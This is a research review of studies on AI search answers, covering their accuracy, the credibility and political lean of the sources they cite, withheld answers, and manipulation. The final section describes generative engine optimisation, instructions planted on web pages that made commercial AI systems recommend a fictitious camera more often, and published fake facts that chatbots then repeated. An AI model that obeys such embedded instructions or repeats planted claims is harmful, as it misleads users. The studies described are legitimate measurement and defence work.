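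Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared 100 verdicts from the public version of HallOumi with people's verdicts. The verdicts differed on 19 statements, and for 16 of them people found support that the model had missed. HallOumi++ is newer and may do better, but if it makes the same kind of mistake, the 56% figure is too high.

Oumi used the same judge, HallOumi++, for both tests, so the judge is a less likely explanation for the rise from 37% to 56%. Longer overviews could account for some of the rise. If every claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, 23% of overviews with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 40% of overviews with ten. Oumi doesn't report whether overviews grew longer under Gemini 3.

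### Google's objections

Google objected that SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes and that its questions are unlike real searches. A faulty key mostly makes a system look less accurate than it is, because it marks right answers wrong. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own selection of about a quarter of the questions with rechecked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points. If mistakes in the key caused a three-point difference and affected overviews by the same amount, correcting them would lower the February error rate by a third, from 9% to 6%.

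Google's argument about real searches is stronger. One SimpleQA question asks when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which very few people will ever type into Google. The overview replied that there was no record of it, but linked to the organisation's own list of members, which includes Ma. Many everyday questions are easier, but other searches ask for advice or an explanation, and a good score on trivia is little evidence that those answers are accurate. The error rate on real searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

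Google could settle this by grading a sample of its own searches and publishing the result. According to The Star, it has published a test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. Google says that overviews do better than Gemini alone because they draw on search results, and the 9% error rate is consistent with that.

### Do the cited pages contain the claims?

Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of claims unsupported in spring 2026. They used trending searches instead of trivia and checked claims against whole pages instead of linked passages. Most of the unsupported claims were missing from the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. Only a contradiction gives much reason to think a claim is false, and even then the page may be wrong instead.

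The failure rate would fall to about 5.3% under the very generous assumption that the social media and video pages the researchers skipped supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them. About 14% of links led to the skipped sites, and a typical overview had eight links, so about 70% of overviews would cite at least one skipped page if those links were spread evenly. The overviews that did cite one produced 60% of the contradicted or unmentioned claims. The links aren't spread evenly, so the 70% is probably too high, but the comparison gives little reason to blame most of the failures on skipped pages.

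Weather forecasts that changed before the researchers saved the cited pages also inflate the failure rate slightly. The climate category contains most of the weather searches but supplied only 128 of the 7,583 overviews. If those overviews had the average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall rate only to about 10.3%.

Health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' data, with 94.8% of claims passing. But when Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, they estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, after correcting for HallOumi's mistakes. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation.

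Support may have declined in those months, but the methods differ enough to explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. The questions in the later study averaged 44 words and came from a collection of realistic health conversations. One unsupported statement in the later study was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Xu and colleagues left out advice, so they would not have checked that statement.

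Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria. Support is easier to check than accuracy, but at least for health, auditors can't use it to estimate accuracy.

### Answers about the news

The best-known studies of news answers tested chatbots and AI search tools, not overviews. In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC. Broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to the German broadcaster DW. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, accuracy in 20% and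 missing context in 14%, and some answers had more than one of these problems.

Gemini raises the total considerably because it had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged 34%. The broadcasters began their questions by asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely do that, and it gives the assistants more chances to attribute something to the wrong outlet. The graders were also judging how the assistants treated work by the graders' own employers, so other people might have set a different threshold for a "significant" problem.

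Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant problem varied widely by question. It was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, a fast-moving story.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the companies have replaced their models since then.

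In a more recent British test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. But chatbots sometimes presented old rules or figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

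Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a narrower test in February 2025, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 requests incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times.

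### Why the percentages don't fit on one scale

| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Answer | Wrong reply to the question | 9% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Correct answer | Any claim that the linked passages don't support | 56% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Claim | No support in the linked passages | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Claim | No support, or conflicting support, in the cited pages | 11% |
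| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Answer | At least one such claim | 58% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Statement with a citation | No support in the cited pages | 43% |
| EBU, mid-2025 | Answer | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| EBU, mid-2025 | Answer | Any significant problem | 45% |
| CJR, February 2025 | Answer | Incorrect details of a news article | Over 60% |

The rate of unsupported content depends heavily on whether you count claims or answers. In Xu and colleagues' rows, 11% of the claims in AI overviews are unsupported, but 58% of those same overviews contain at least one unsupported claim. Oumi's figure for answers is nearly the same, but its figure for claims differs by a factor of three.

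The definition of "wrong" also differs between studies. A chatbot that can't match a quotation to its article fails the Tow Center's test even if it could summarise the story accurately. An answer to the EBU's questions can fail for lack of context even if it contains no false statement. Comparing Google's 9% with ChatGPT's 134 failures in 200 therefore wouldn't show which is more reliable. Comparisons within one study are much safer, such as the rise in correct answers from 85% to 91% or the drop in the BBC's problem rate from 51% to 37%.

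### Fifty-seven million errors an hour?

Press reports turned the SimpleQA results into "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour, often given as 57 million. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 10% of that is 57 million. But this treats every search as if it produced an overview. The calculation needs another factor:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × trigger rate × error rate

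At Pew Research Center's trigger rate of 18%, the total falls to about 10 million. Using other published trigger rates and the same 10% error rate gives a wide range:

| Trigger rate | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% (the press calculation) | 57 million |
| 43% (Similarweb, 2026) | 25 million |
| 18% (Pew, 2025) | 10 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues, 2026) | 8 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, puts the number of inaccurate answers at up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. That matches the result of assuming that half of all searches produce an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong.

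All these totals assume that overviews fail as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. At an 18% trigger rate, an error rate of 3% would mean 3 million wrong answers an hour, and 20% would mean 21 million. Outsiders have estimates of the trigger rate, but no good estimate of the error rate on real searches.

### Wrong compared with what?

Even 10 million wrong answers an hour could be an improvement if people would otherwise have taken more wrong answers from the ordinary results. If people believe what they read, the effect of overviews is:

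added errors = overviews shown × (error rate with an overview − error rate without one)

An 18% trigger rate means about 103 million overviews an hour. Suppose 10% of them mislead people, while ordinary results would have misled people in 8% of the same searches (all the error rates here are invented). Overviews then add about 2 million errors an hour. If ordinary results would have misled people in 13% of those searches, overviews prevent about 3 million errors an hour.

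Searchers would have been better off with only the ordinary results in some cases, but not necessarily in others. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. Another overview misdated the opening of the Bob Marley museum, but one of its sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both the right year and the wrong one, so someone reading that page might have made the same mistake.

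The ordinary results page is the right baseline for deciding whether Google should show overviews, because it is what people would get instead. Comparing overviews with a human expert's answers is useful for finding faults, but most people don't have an expert available when they search. Comparing them with no answer makes sense where a confident mistake is worse than not knowing, as with a drug dose. Assistants seldom decline to answer, and in the EBU study they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

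In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared AI overviews with ordinary search results, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs. They ran the questions on Baidu, Bing and Sogou early in 2026. For the ordinary results, they simulated a "lazy" reader who accepts the first clear yes or no. This reader got 61.6% to 71.8% of questions right, depending on the search engine, while AI overviews got 56.3% to 61.3% right.

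The overviews scored lower mainly because about one in five gave no clear answer, which counted as wrong. When they did answer clearly, they were about as accurate as the ordinary results. An overview that calls the evidence mixed may still be more useful than a first result that wrongly says yes. Neither did very well, though. The correct answer was yes for 69% of the questions, so answering yes every time would have beaten every overview and come close to the best search engine. An AI model also produced the answer key, using a passage of text for each question.

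Other comparisons suggest that the result depends on the product and the task. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how AI tools and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots were less likely than search engines to repeat the stories uncritically, but AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), Baidu's researchers had professional annotators compare the company's AI search with its ordinary search. The gain from AI search ranged from nothing to 13%, depending on how complex the search was, but the annotators judged overall quality, not just accuracy.

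The Tow Center's test also has a baseline, but it favours ordinary search because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in the top three results. The test therefore shows AI tools failing at something ordinary search can do, but the excerpts couldn't include cases where only the AI tools succeeded.

A page of links helps only people who read it, so measuring what people believe afterwards is better still. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, compared two groups that used an experimental AI assistant with a group that searched for themselves and a group that had no help. At a follow-up, the self-searchers judged 77.1% of claims correctly, the AI groups about 58%, and the group without help 49.3%. Only 45.8% of the self-searchers returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may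 have been unusually diligent. But even if the dropouts in every group had scored 49.3%, the same as the group without help, the self-searchers would still have led the AI groups by about 62% to 56%.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial on three medical questions, using overviews they had deliberately made wrong, so the trial can't show whether real overviews leave people better informed on balance. Some participants also had a chatbot that coached them in checking sources, but it did not significantly improve their answers.

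Agarwal and Sen's field experiment on clicks comes closer to real use. Xu and colleagues report that overviews in the experiment reduced clicks without making users more satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, since people can be happy with a wrong answer. Repeating the experiment with a short test of what people learned from their searches would give a direct estimate of the errors that overviews add or prevent.

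## Do the answers favour some sources or political views?

An AI search answer can be biased in the sources it cites or in what it says, and a company can also introduce bias by withholding answers on some subjects. Each needs its own test, because an answer could give a balanced account of abortion law drawn entirely from one side's campaign sites. In a February 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use AI chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

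### Are the cited websites less credible?

Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited more low-credibility websites than the ordinary results for the same searches did, but Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible ones.

Both teams used source credibility scores, which rate a website's general reliability. Aral and colleagues took theirs from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates more than 9,200 media sources. Failed fact checks make up 40% of its factual rating, and the rest depends on sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness. Xu and colleagues used PC1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and ordinary people. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

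On the PC1 scale, the overviews' sources beat the full first page of results by 0.110. But those pages held about 32 links each, and half of the links led to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Few readers get far down such a page, so Xu and colleagues also compared overviews with only the top results:

| Ordinary results included | Overview average | Ordinary average | Gap |
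|---|---|---|---|
| Top link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| Top 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| Top 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| Top 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Full first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The sites that overviews cite are slightly less credible than the top link. The difference is 0.037, about a quarter of the gap between Reuters and *The New York Times*. Overviews therefore cite sites about as credible as the top few results, and much more credible than the page as a whole.

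This may explain part of the disagreement. Aral and colleagues collected their results through SerpApi, which returned about nine ordinary results per search in the study by Grossman and colleagues. If Aral and colleagues got pages of about that length, their comparison is closer to the top-10 row than to the full page. That row still favours overviews, though, so there must be other causes.

One reason for the conflict may be that the teams used the scores differently. When Xu and colleagues switched to Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings, overviews still scored higher, so the choice of rater isn't enough to explain it. But Aral and colleagues merged "medium" and "low" credibility into one "low" group. Suppose 100 ordinary links include 80 to high-rated sites, 10 to medium and 10 to low, while 100 overview links include 75, 24 and 1. If medium and low are merged, overviews look worse,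 with 25 low links against 20. If high counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0, overviews look better, averaging 0.87 against 0.85.

Combining the medium and low ratings probably matters in practice. Grossman and colleagues used the same rater for searches about politicians and found that 11.4% of overview sources and 10.6% of ordinary ones were rated medium or low, but only 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively, were rated low. The sources that Aral and colleagues call low-credibility may therefore be mostly medium-rated.

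Xu and colleagues also used two scores that cover a different set of sites, and the gap almost vanished, at +0.013 with one and −0.007 with the other. With PC1, the gap was also less than 0.01 on the links those scores covered. The most likely reason is that the two scores leave out big social platforms. If so, overviews score higher than the full page because they cite Facebook and Instagram less, not because they cite better news sites.

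Missing ratings are a bigger problem for Aral and colleagues, who could rate only 18.7% of the overviews' sources and 20.8% of the ordinary ones. In the lawn example, a list of media ratings would probably omit both the university gardening page and the herbicide maker. If overviews did 5 points worse among the fifth of links that have ratings, doing 1.25 points better among the other four-fifths would cancel the difference. PC1 covered more, with 60.4% of overview links and 48.6% of ordinary ones, but that still leaves a lot of room for error.

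The two studies also used different searches. Aral and colleagues used old question collections, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, more than half of them about sport. Trending topics may fill the ordinary results with social media posts, which would make overviews look good by comparison. Social, video and forum sites supplied 50% of the first-page links for sport but 27% for health. But the full-page gap favoured overviews in all 19 topics, including health, so the mix of topics can't fully explain it.

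Google may also have improved its choice of sources between the two studies. Aral and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and Google had moved overviews to a newer Gemini model before Xu and colleagues started in March 2026. Researchers could narrow down the causes of the disagreement by applying both scores to both sets of saved results, cut to the same number of links. Any that remained would have to come from differences in the searches or the year.

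A website's score is also a poor guide to the credibility of a particular page. Facebook's score of 0.407 applies to both a hospital's page and a conspiracy group. Credible sources don't guarantee a faithful summary either, since Xu and colleagues found almost no connection between the credibility of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims.

### Which websites gain and lose?

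Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. On average, these domains were slightly more credible than the ones that did appear.

Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages instead of whole sites, using 11,500 searches. Overviews and ordinary results overlapped by 18%, so two lists of nine links would share about three. Random variation between runs explains only some of the difference, since overviews from two simultaneous runs of the same search overlapped by 66%. But low overlap alone isn't evidence of bias. Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with Google's overviews, and both search engines may be returning good pages.

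The evidence on whether overviews favour popular websites is mixed. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited the 1,000 most popular sites more often than ordinary results did, and obscure sites less often. Grossman and colleagues, using a different popularity ranking, found the opposite. In their data, the top 1,000 sites supplied 37.8% of ordinary results, 36.5% of overview sources and 27.9% of Gemini's sources. The difference between ordinary results and overviews was much larger for the top-ranked source, which came from one of those sites in 52.7% of ordinary results and 40.0% of overviews. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the ten most common sites supplied 54.5% of first-page links but only 29.7% of overview citations.

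Both overviews and Gemini cited Google-owned sites more than ordinary search did, and government and educational sites less. YouTube, which Google owns, was also the most cited site in the overviews Xu and colleagues studied, with 5.5% of citations. Google's system may favour the company's own sites, or video transcripts may be easy for it to summarise. We can't tell which from citation counts.

Publishers also affect which sources are available. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*, that appeared regularly in ordinary results and overviews but never in Gemini's answers. All of them use the Google-Extended setting to keep their pages out of Gemini. Google says this doesn't affect overviews, yet sites that use the setting this way also appeared less often in overviews than in ordinary results.

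### How many of the cited pages did AI write?

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They extracted text from 19,154 of the cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages. The share ranged from about 7% for ChatGPT to more than a quarter for Copilot.

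The true share of AI-written pages may be higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 newly generated ones, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it misses 31% of AI-written pages everywhere and never flags human writing, the true share is 0.16 ÷ 0.69, or about 23%. With only 200 human texts tested, its false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%, which would lower the estimate to about 22%. If people wrote some of the 105 articles, Pangram missed fewer than it seems and the true share is closer to 16%.

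AI-written pages can be accurate, and some of the flagged ones were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. A credibility score for the whole archive would not reveal them. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test ordinary search results, so their figures can't show whether chatbots favour AI-written pages or whether such pages are just common on the web. Companies may also have planted some of them to influence the answers.

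### Do the sources lean left or right?

Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites and more right-leaning and centrist ones than ordinary results did. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations in answers to real users' questions and reported a "pronounced liberal bias". Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 26.3% from Google's, while right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%.

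Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Aral and colleagues compared AI answers with ordinary results, while Yang compared left-leaning citations with right-leaning ones. In an invented example, ordinary results might have 30 left-leaning links for every five right-leaning ones, and AI answers might have 25 for every six. The AI answers would then favour left-leaning sources, but less than ordinary results do, which is consistent with both findings.

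The political labels given to sources also have problems. Aral and colleagues counted "pro-science" sites as centrist, so citing more medical sites would look like a move to the political centre. Yang's labels depend on which Americans shared a site on Twitter. By that measure, the French newspaper *Le Monde*, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina count as left-leaning. Also, only 9% of the citations Yang studied were to news, and most of the questions were unrelated to politics.

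More recently, Hagar wanted a balanced set of articles on five explicitly political questions for an experiment on the 2026 US midterms. Hagar started with articles that chatbots had cited in September 2026, but for three of the questions, too few of them were right-leaning to make a balanced set. The shortage could reflect a bias in the chatbots, or right-leaning outlets may have published less on those questions or blocked AI crawlers more often.

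### Does the text take sides?

Grossman and colleagues ran 1,000 debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots. The overviews began with a yes or a no 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini's answers. Some gave both sides further down, but many readers probably stop at the first sentence. Whether a yes to "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", another of the questions, is biased depends on whether the auditor compares it with public opinion, existing law or a refusal to take sides.

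Forum AI's researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The chatbots also cited state-controlled media, such as China's *Global Times*, in 35% of answers about foreign policy. That figure doesn't separate answers that reasonably cite these outlets for a government's position from answers that wrongly treat them as neutral authorities.

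The result also depends on the task. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) describes a US test of writing help in which every model leaned towards the Democratic Party. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries made news less biased. A model may well favour one party when writing an essay and still make a partisan article less biased when summarizing it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) also found that a model's measured political lean depends on the test. Search answers are closer to summaries than to essays, so the many studies that give chatbots political questionnaires are weak evidence of how search answers lean.

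*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Before the 2024 European elections, the researchers ran neutral searches such as "european parliament parties" from five countries and counted which political groups the results mentioned. They compared each group's share of mentions with its share of the vote in the previous election, its standing in the polls and its share of news coverage.

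Google's ordinary results over-represented the radical right by 32 percentage points compared with past votes, 30 compared with polls and 17 compared with news coverage. ChatGPT also over-represented the radical right compared with votes and polls, but did not mention it more than the news media did.

None of these baselines is neutral. Past votes favour established parties, and news coverage reflects journalists' choices. Giving every party an equal share would put a tiny party level with the government. Damião and colleagues also did not measure tone, so a story about a party's corruption trial would count as visibility for that party. Their chatbot results come from only 205 answers by 2024 models, and the version of ChatGPT they used had no web access.

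Balance can mislead on factual questions. An overview that gave equal space to both sides of whether vaccines cause autism would badly misrepresent the evidence. Auditors can avoid some disputes over the correct answer by changing only the party named in a question and checking whether the answers differ in tone or length, or whether one version gets no answer. Real differences between the parties can still justify different answers, however. *Polistemics* (2026) notes that there is no standard audit of political information from language models, so each team still chooses its own baseline.

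### Does the language of the question matter?

Yang describes a study in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai questioned Copilot in five languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. In every language, Copilot relied mainly on English-language sources from Britain and the United States. Those outlets may be reliable, but they cover Taiwanese politics for foreign readers.

Language can also determine whether people get an answer at all. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Google produced an overview for about 97% of searches in both Chinese and English. Baidu, China's largest search engine, produced one for 82% of Chinese searches and 4% of English ones. Baidu presumably built the feature for Chinese speakers, so its low English rate may not reflect any judgement about content. Damião and colleagues found that chatbots' refusals to answer election questions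 varied substantially between European countries, which is harder to explain.

### When Google withholds an answer

Political searches triggered overviews 7.5% of the time, against 13.7% for all searches. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to undisclosed editorial choices, but Google's caution about breaking news may explain much of it. Trending searches about politics are largely about fresh news. So are those about sports, which also had a low rate (9.8%) even though sports is rarely a sensitive subject. Google doesn't block overviews on politics altogether, since nearly all of Grossman and colleagues' searches about individual politicians produced one.

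There is better evidence that election questions get special treatment. States United, a US non-profit, tested how AI products answered voters' questions. Its report *AI and Elections* reports that Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links from about 2 February 2026, and that the change seemed more pronounced for election questions. Removing the summaries avoided one source of error, but the lists did not consistently direct voters to official state websites.

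Aral and colleagues found no overviews in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba in autumn 2025. China is a separate case because the government blocks Google there, so *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) used Baidu for its Chinese searches. France is harder to explain because people there use Google's ordinary search freely. The absence may have had legal or commercial causes unrelated to the content of the answers, but saved search results can't show which causes were responsible.

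The share of Covid searches that got an overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, which is the clearest sign of a rule about one subject. The figures come from only 74 searches, but sampling error can't explain a change that large. In 2024, 51% of other health searches got an overview. A general lack of confidence in the model's medical answers would have lowered that rate too, so Google was almost certainly holding back answers about Covid in particular.

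The reason it stopped is less clear. Aral and colleagues write that the change came "almost overnight" after President Trump's January 2025 order on online speech. But they collected no data between early November 2024 and late August 2025, so Google could have made the change at any time in those months. They also found that only half of the AI answers about Covid, a subject Google had previously avoided, included references, compared with 92% of other answers.

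It is sensible to withhold some overviews. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues saw an overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. The only cited source for his win was a satirical Facebook post. A similar mistake on election night could do far more damage, and readers still have the ordinary search results when Google withholds an overview. The political overviews that Google did show in spring 2026 were unusually well supported, with 93.7% of claims passing Xu and colleagues' check. Google may have shown them only when it was confident, but political claims may also be easier to support.

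But a cautious company still makes editorial choices, and Google makes them without publishing its rules. It could be cautious and still publish a list of restricted subjects and the dates of any changes. That might help people who want to evade the rules, but much less than publishing the ranking code would.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether Google applies its rules evenly. Grossman and colleagues got no overview for about 60 of their searches about politicians. If those politicians were mostly from one party, that would be much stronger evidence of political bias than a low rate of overviews across all political searches.

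## How easily can outsiders manipulate the answers?

An AI search answer draws on other people's web pages, so anyone who can get a page retrieved may be able to change the answer. Pages published for this purpose are called planted content. People also try to manipulate ordinary search engines, but a ranked list gives readers some protection. A planted page in 40th place gets almost no visitors, and one that reaches the top still appears under its own name, next to its competitors. A model may use a page that few people would have clicked and blend its claims with those from other pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) cites an audit in which 53% of the websites in AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top 100. Many of those sites are good, but few readers would have found them in the ordinary results.

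The risk is greatest in a data void, where so little reliable material exists that a false page may be the best match. Anyone can create a void by inventing a name, and people also encounter them when they look up a new rumour, a tiny company or a stranger from a dating app. Google doesn't publish how often it succeeds in withholding overviews in such cases.

### Three ways to measure it

| Method | Outcome measured | Control needed | What it can't show |
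|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulation | How much an altered page gains in citations, rank or share of the answer | The unaltered page, with the same question and the same competing pages | Whether a real search would retrieve the page |
| Live test with invented facts | How often answers cite the planted page or repeat details found only there | The same searches before publication, and searches for invented names that nobody has published | What happens when many other pages cover the subject |
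| Search for traces of a real campaign | How often answers repeat the campaign's claims or cite its sites | Similar false claims that the campaign didn't spread | Whether the campaign caused the answer, unless such a control exists |

### Altering pages in the laboratory

Generative engine optimisation is the practice of rewriting pages so that AI search answers use them more. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the practice its name and reported that it could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, rewrote one of the five pages, and compared the answers with those based on the original page. They measured visibility as the share of the answer's words that came from sentences citing the page, with earlier sentences counting more:

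weight of a sentence = number of words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)

In a ten-sentence answer, each word in the first sentence counts for 0.90 and each word in the last for 0.37.

The most effective rewrite added quotations, which raised the page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, according to Martinez. The page was already one of only five that the model could use, so this doesn't show that adding quotations makes a page rank highly in ChatGPT, as marketers often claim. In a test on Perplexity, gains reached up to 37% on a different measure, but the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

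*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) later found much smaller effects. It tested similar rewrites on about 1,900 searches and measured whether the answer cited the page earlier. By Martinez's count, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the list given to the model helped far more than rewriting it, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods. These results don't show that the 2023 figures were wrong, because the two studies measured different outcomes.

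A third simulation, SAGEO Arena, made pages compete for retrieval among 171,003 documents. Martinez reports that rewriting the main text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 6% less likely to be cited. A rewrite that makes a page more appealing to the model can therefore also make it harder to find.

These studies tested techniques that an honest business might use, but an attacker can also write instructions aimed at the model instead of the reader. In one experiment that Martinez describes, commercial AI systems recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time without such instructions and 59.4% of the time with them, so the attack added about 25 percentage points. The companies have since changed their products, so the same attack may no longer work.

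### Publishing harmless inventions

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a web page about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that it took about 20 minutes to get ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to recognise Germain's invented talent. Google's data showed essentially no search interest in the topic, so the page had little competition. According to Futurism, the trick worked because the models had to search the web for information missing from their training data. Lily Ray, a search-marketing expert, told the BBC that chatbots were much easier to trick than Google had been two or three years earlier. This single case shows that such manipulation is possible, but it can't establish how often it works.

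*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a larger test. The researchers invented ten harmless subjects, including products, places and foods, and published three posts about each. Every day for a week, they ran three searches per subject on ten AI search platforms. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a marker, a detail the researchers had made up so they could recognise it later. One marker was "742 favorability votes", a figure that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance. One subject failed, apparently because the platforms misread its name.

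The 32.4% figure is probably high even for invented subjects, because the researchers posted on the three sites that had worked best in an earlier experiment. It is also less precise than a figure based on 2,100 independent answers, because the answers cover only ten subjects. If the correlation between answers about the same subject were 0.2 (an assumed figure), the design effect would reduce the 2,100 answers to the equivalent of about 49 independent ones, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

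Early in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team at the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens, and described it in two blog posts and two research reports. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini was explaining its cause. The chatbots had probably found it by searching, since a few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model. Some answers mentioned the disease when users had only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Planted content can therefore reach people who have never heard the invented name, though in this case it probably had little competition from other pages about that combination of symptom and cause.

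### Why success on obscure subjects doesn't carry over

Testers often choose subjects on which they are likely to succeed. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested pages written for 56 made-up claims and excluded candidate claims that did not clearly create a data void. This is a sensible way to study data voids, but the resulting success rate can't be applied to ordinary searches.

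Suppose someone invents a weedkiller called Lawnarex and publishes three pages about it. A search for "what is Lawnarex" has only those three pages to draw on. A search for "best weedkiller for lawns" might also match 5,000 genuine pages. If an answer cites eight pages chosen at random, the chance that it cites at least one of the three planted pages is:

1 − (1 − 3/5,003)⁸ ≈ 0.5%

To reach the 32.4% found for invented subjects, the tester would need about 250 planted pages. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes search engines choose pages at random, when they tend to favour established ones. Even if a planted page is cited, the seven others cited with it may contradict it.

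Martinez describes a study of 112 real start-ups that found a similar gap. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the companies' products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general searches for that kind of product. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. The start-ups weren't planting false pages, but the results show that it is much easier for a product to be found by name than to be recommended.

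On a contested popular subject such as vaccines, a false claim also has to compete with pages from health agencies and fact-checkers, and companies may filter the subject more strictly. But an organised campaign may back the claim with thousands of pages instead of three. The success rate for hot dogs or Lawnarex doesn't show whether such a campaign would outweigh those obstacles.

To estimate how many answers planted content affects through data voids, an auditor needs three numbers:

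share of answers affected = share of answers about data voids × share of those whose void someone has filled × success rate in filled voids

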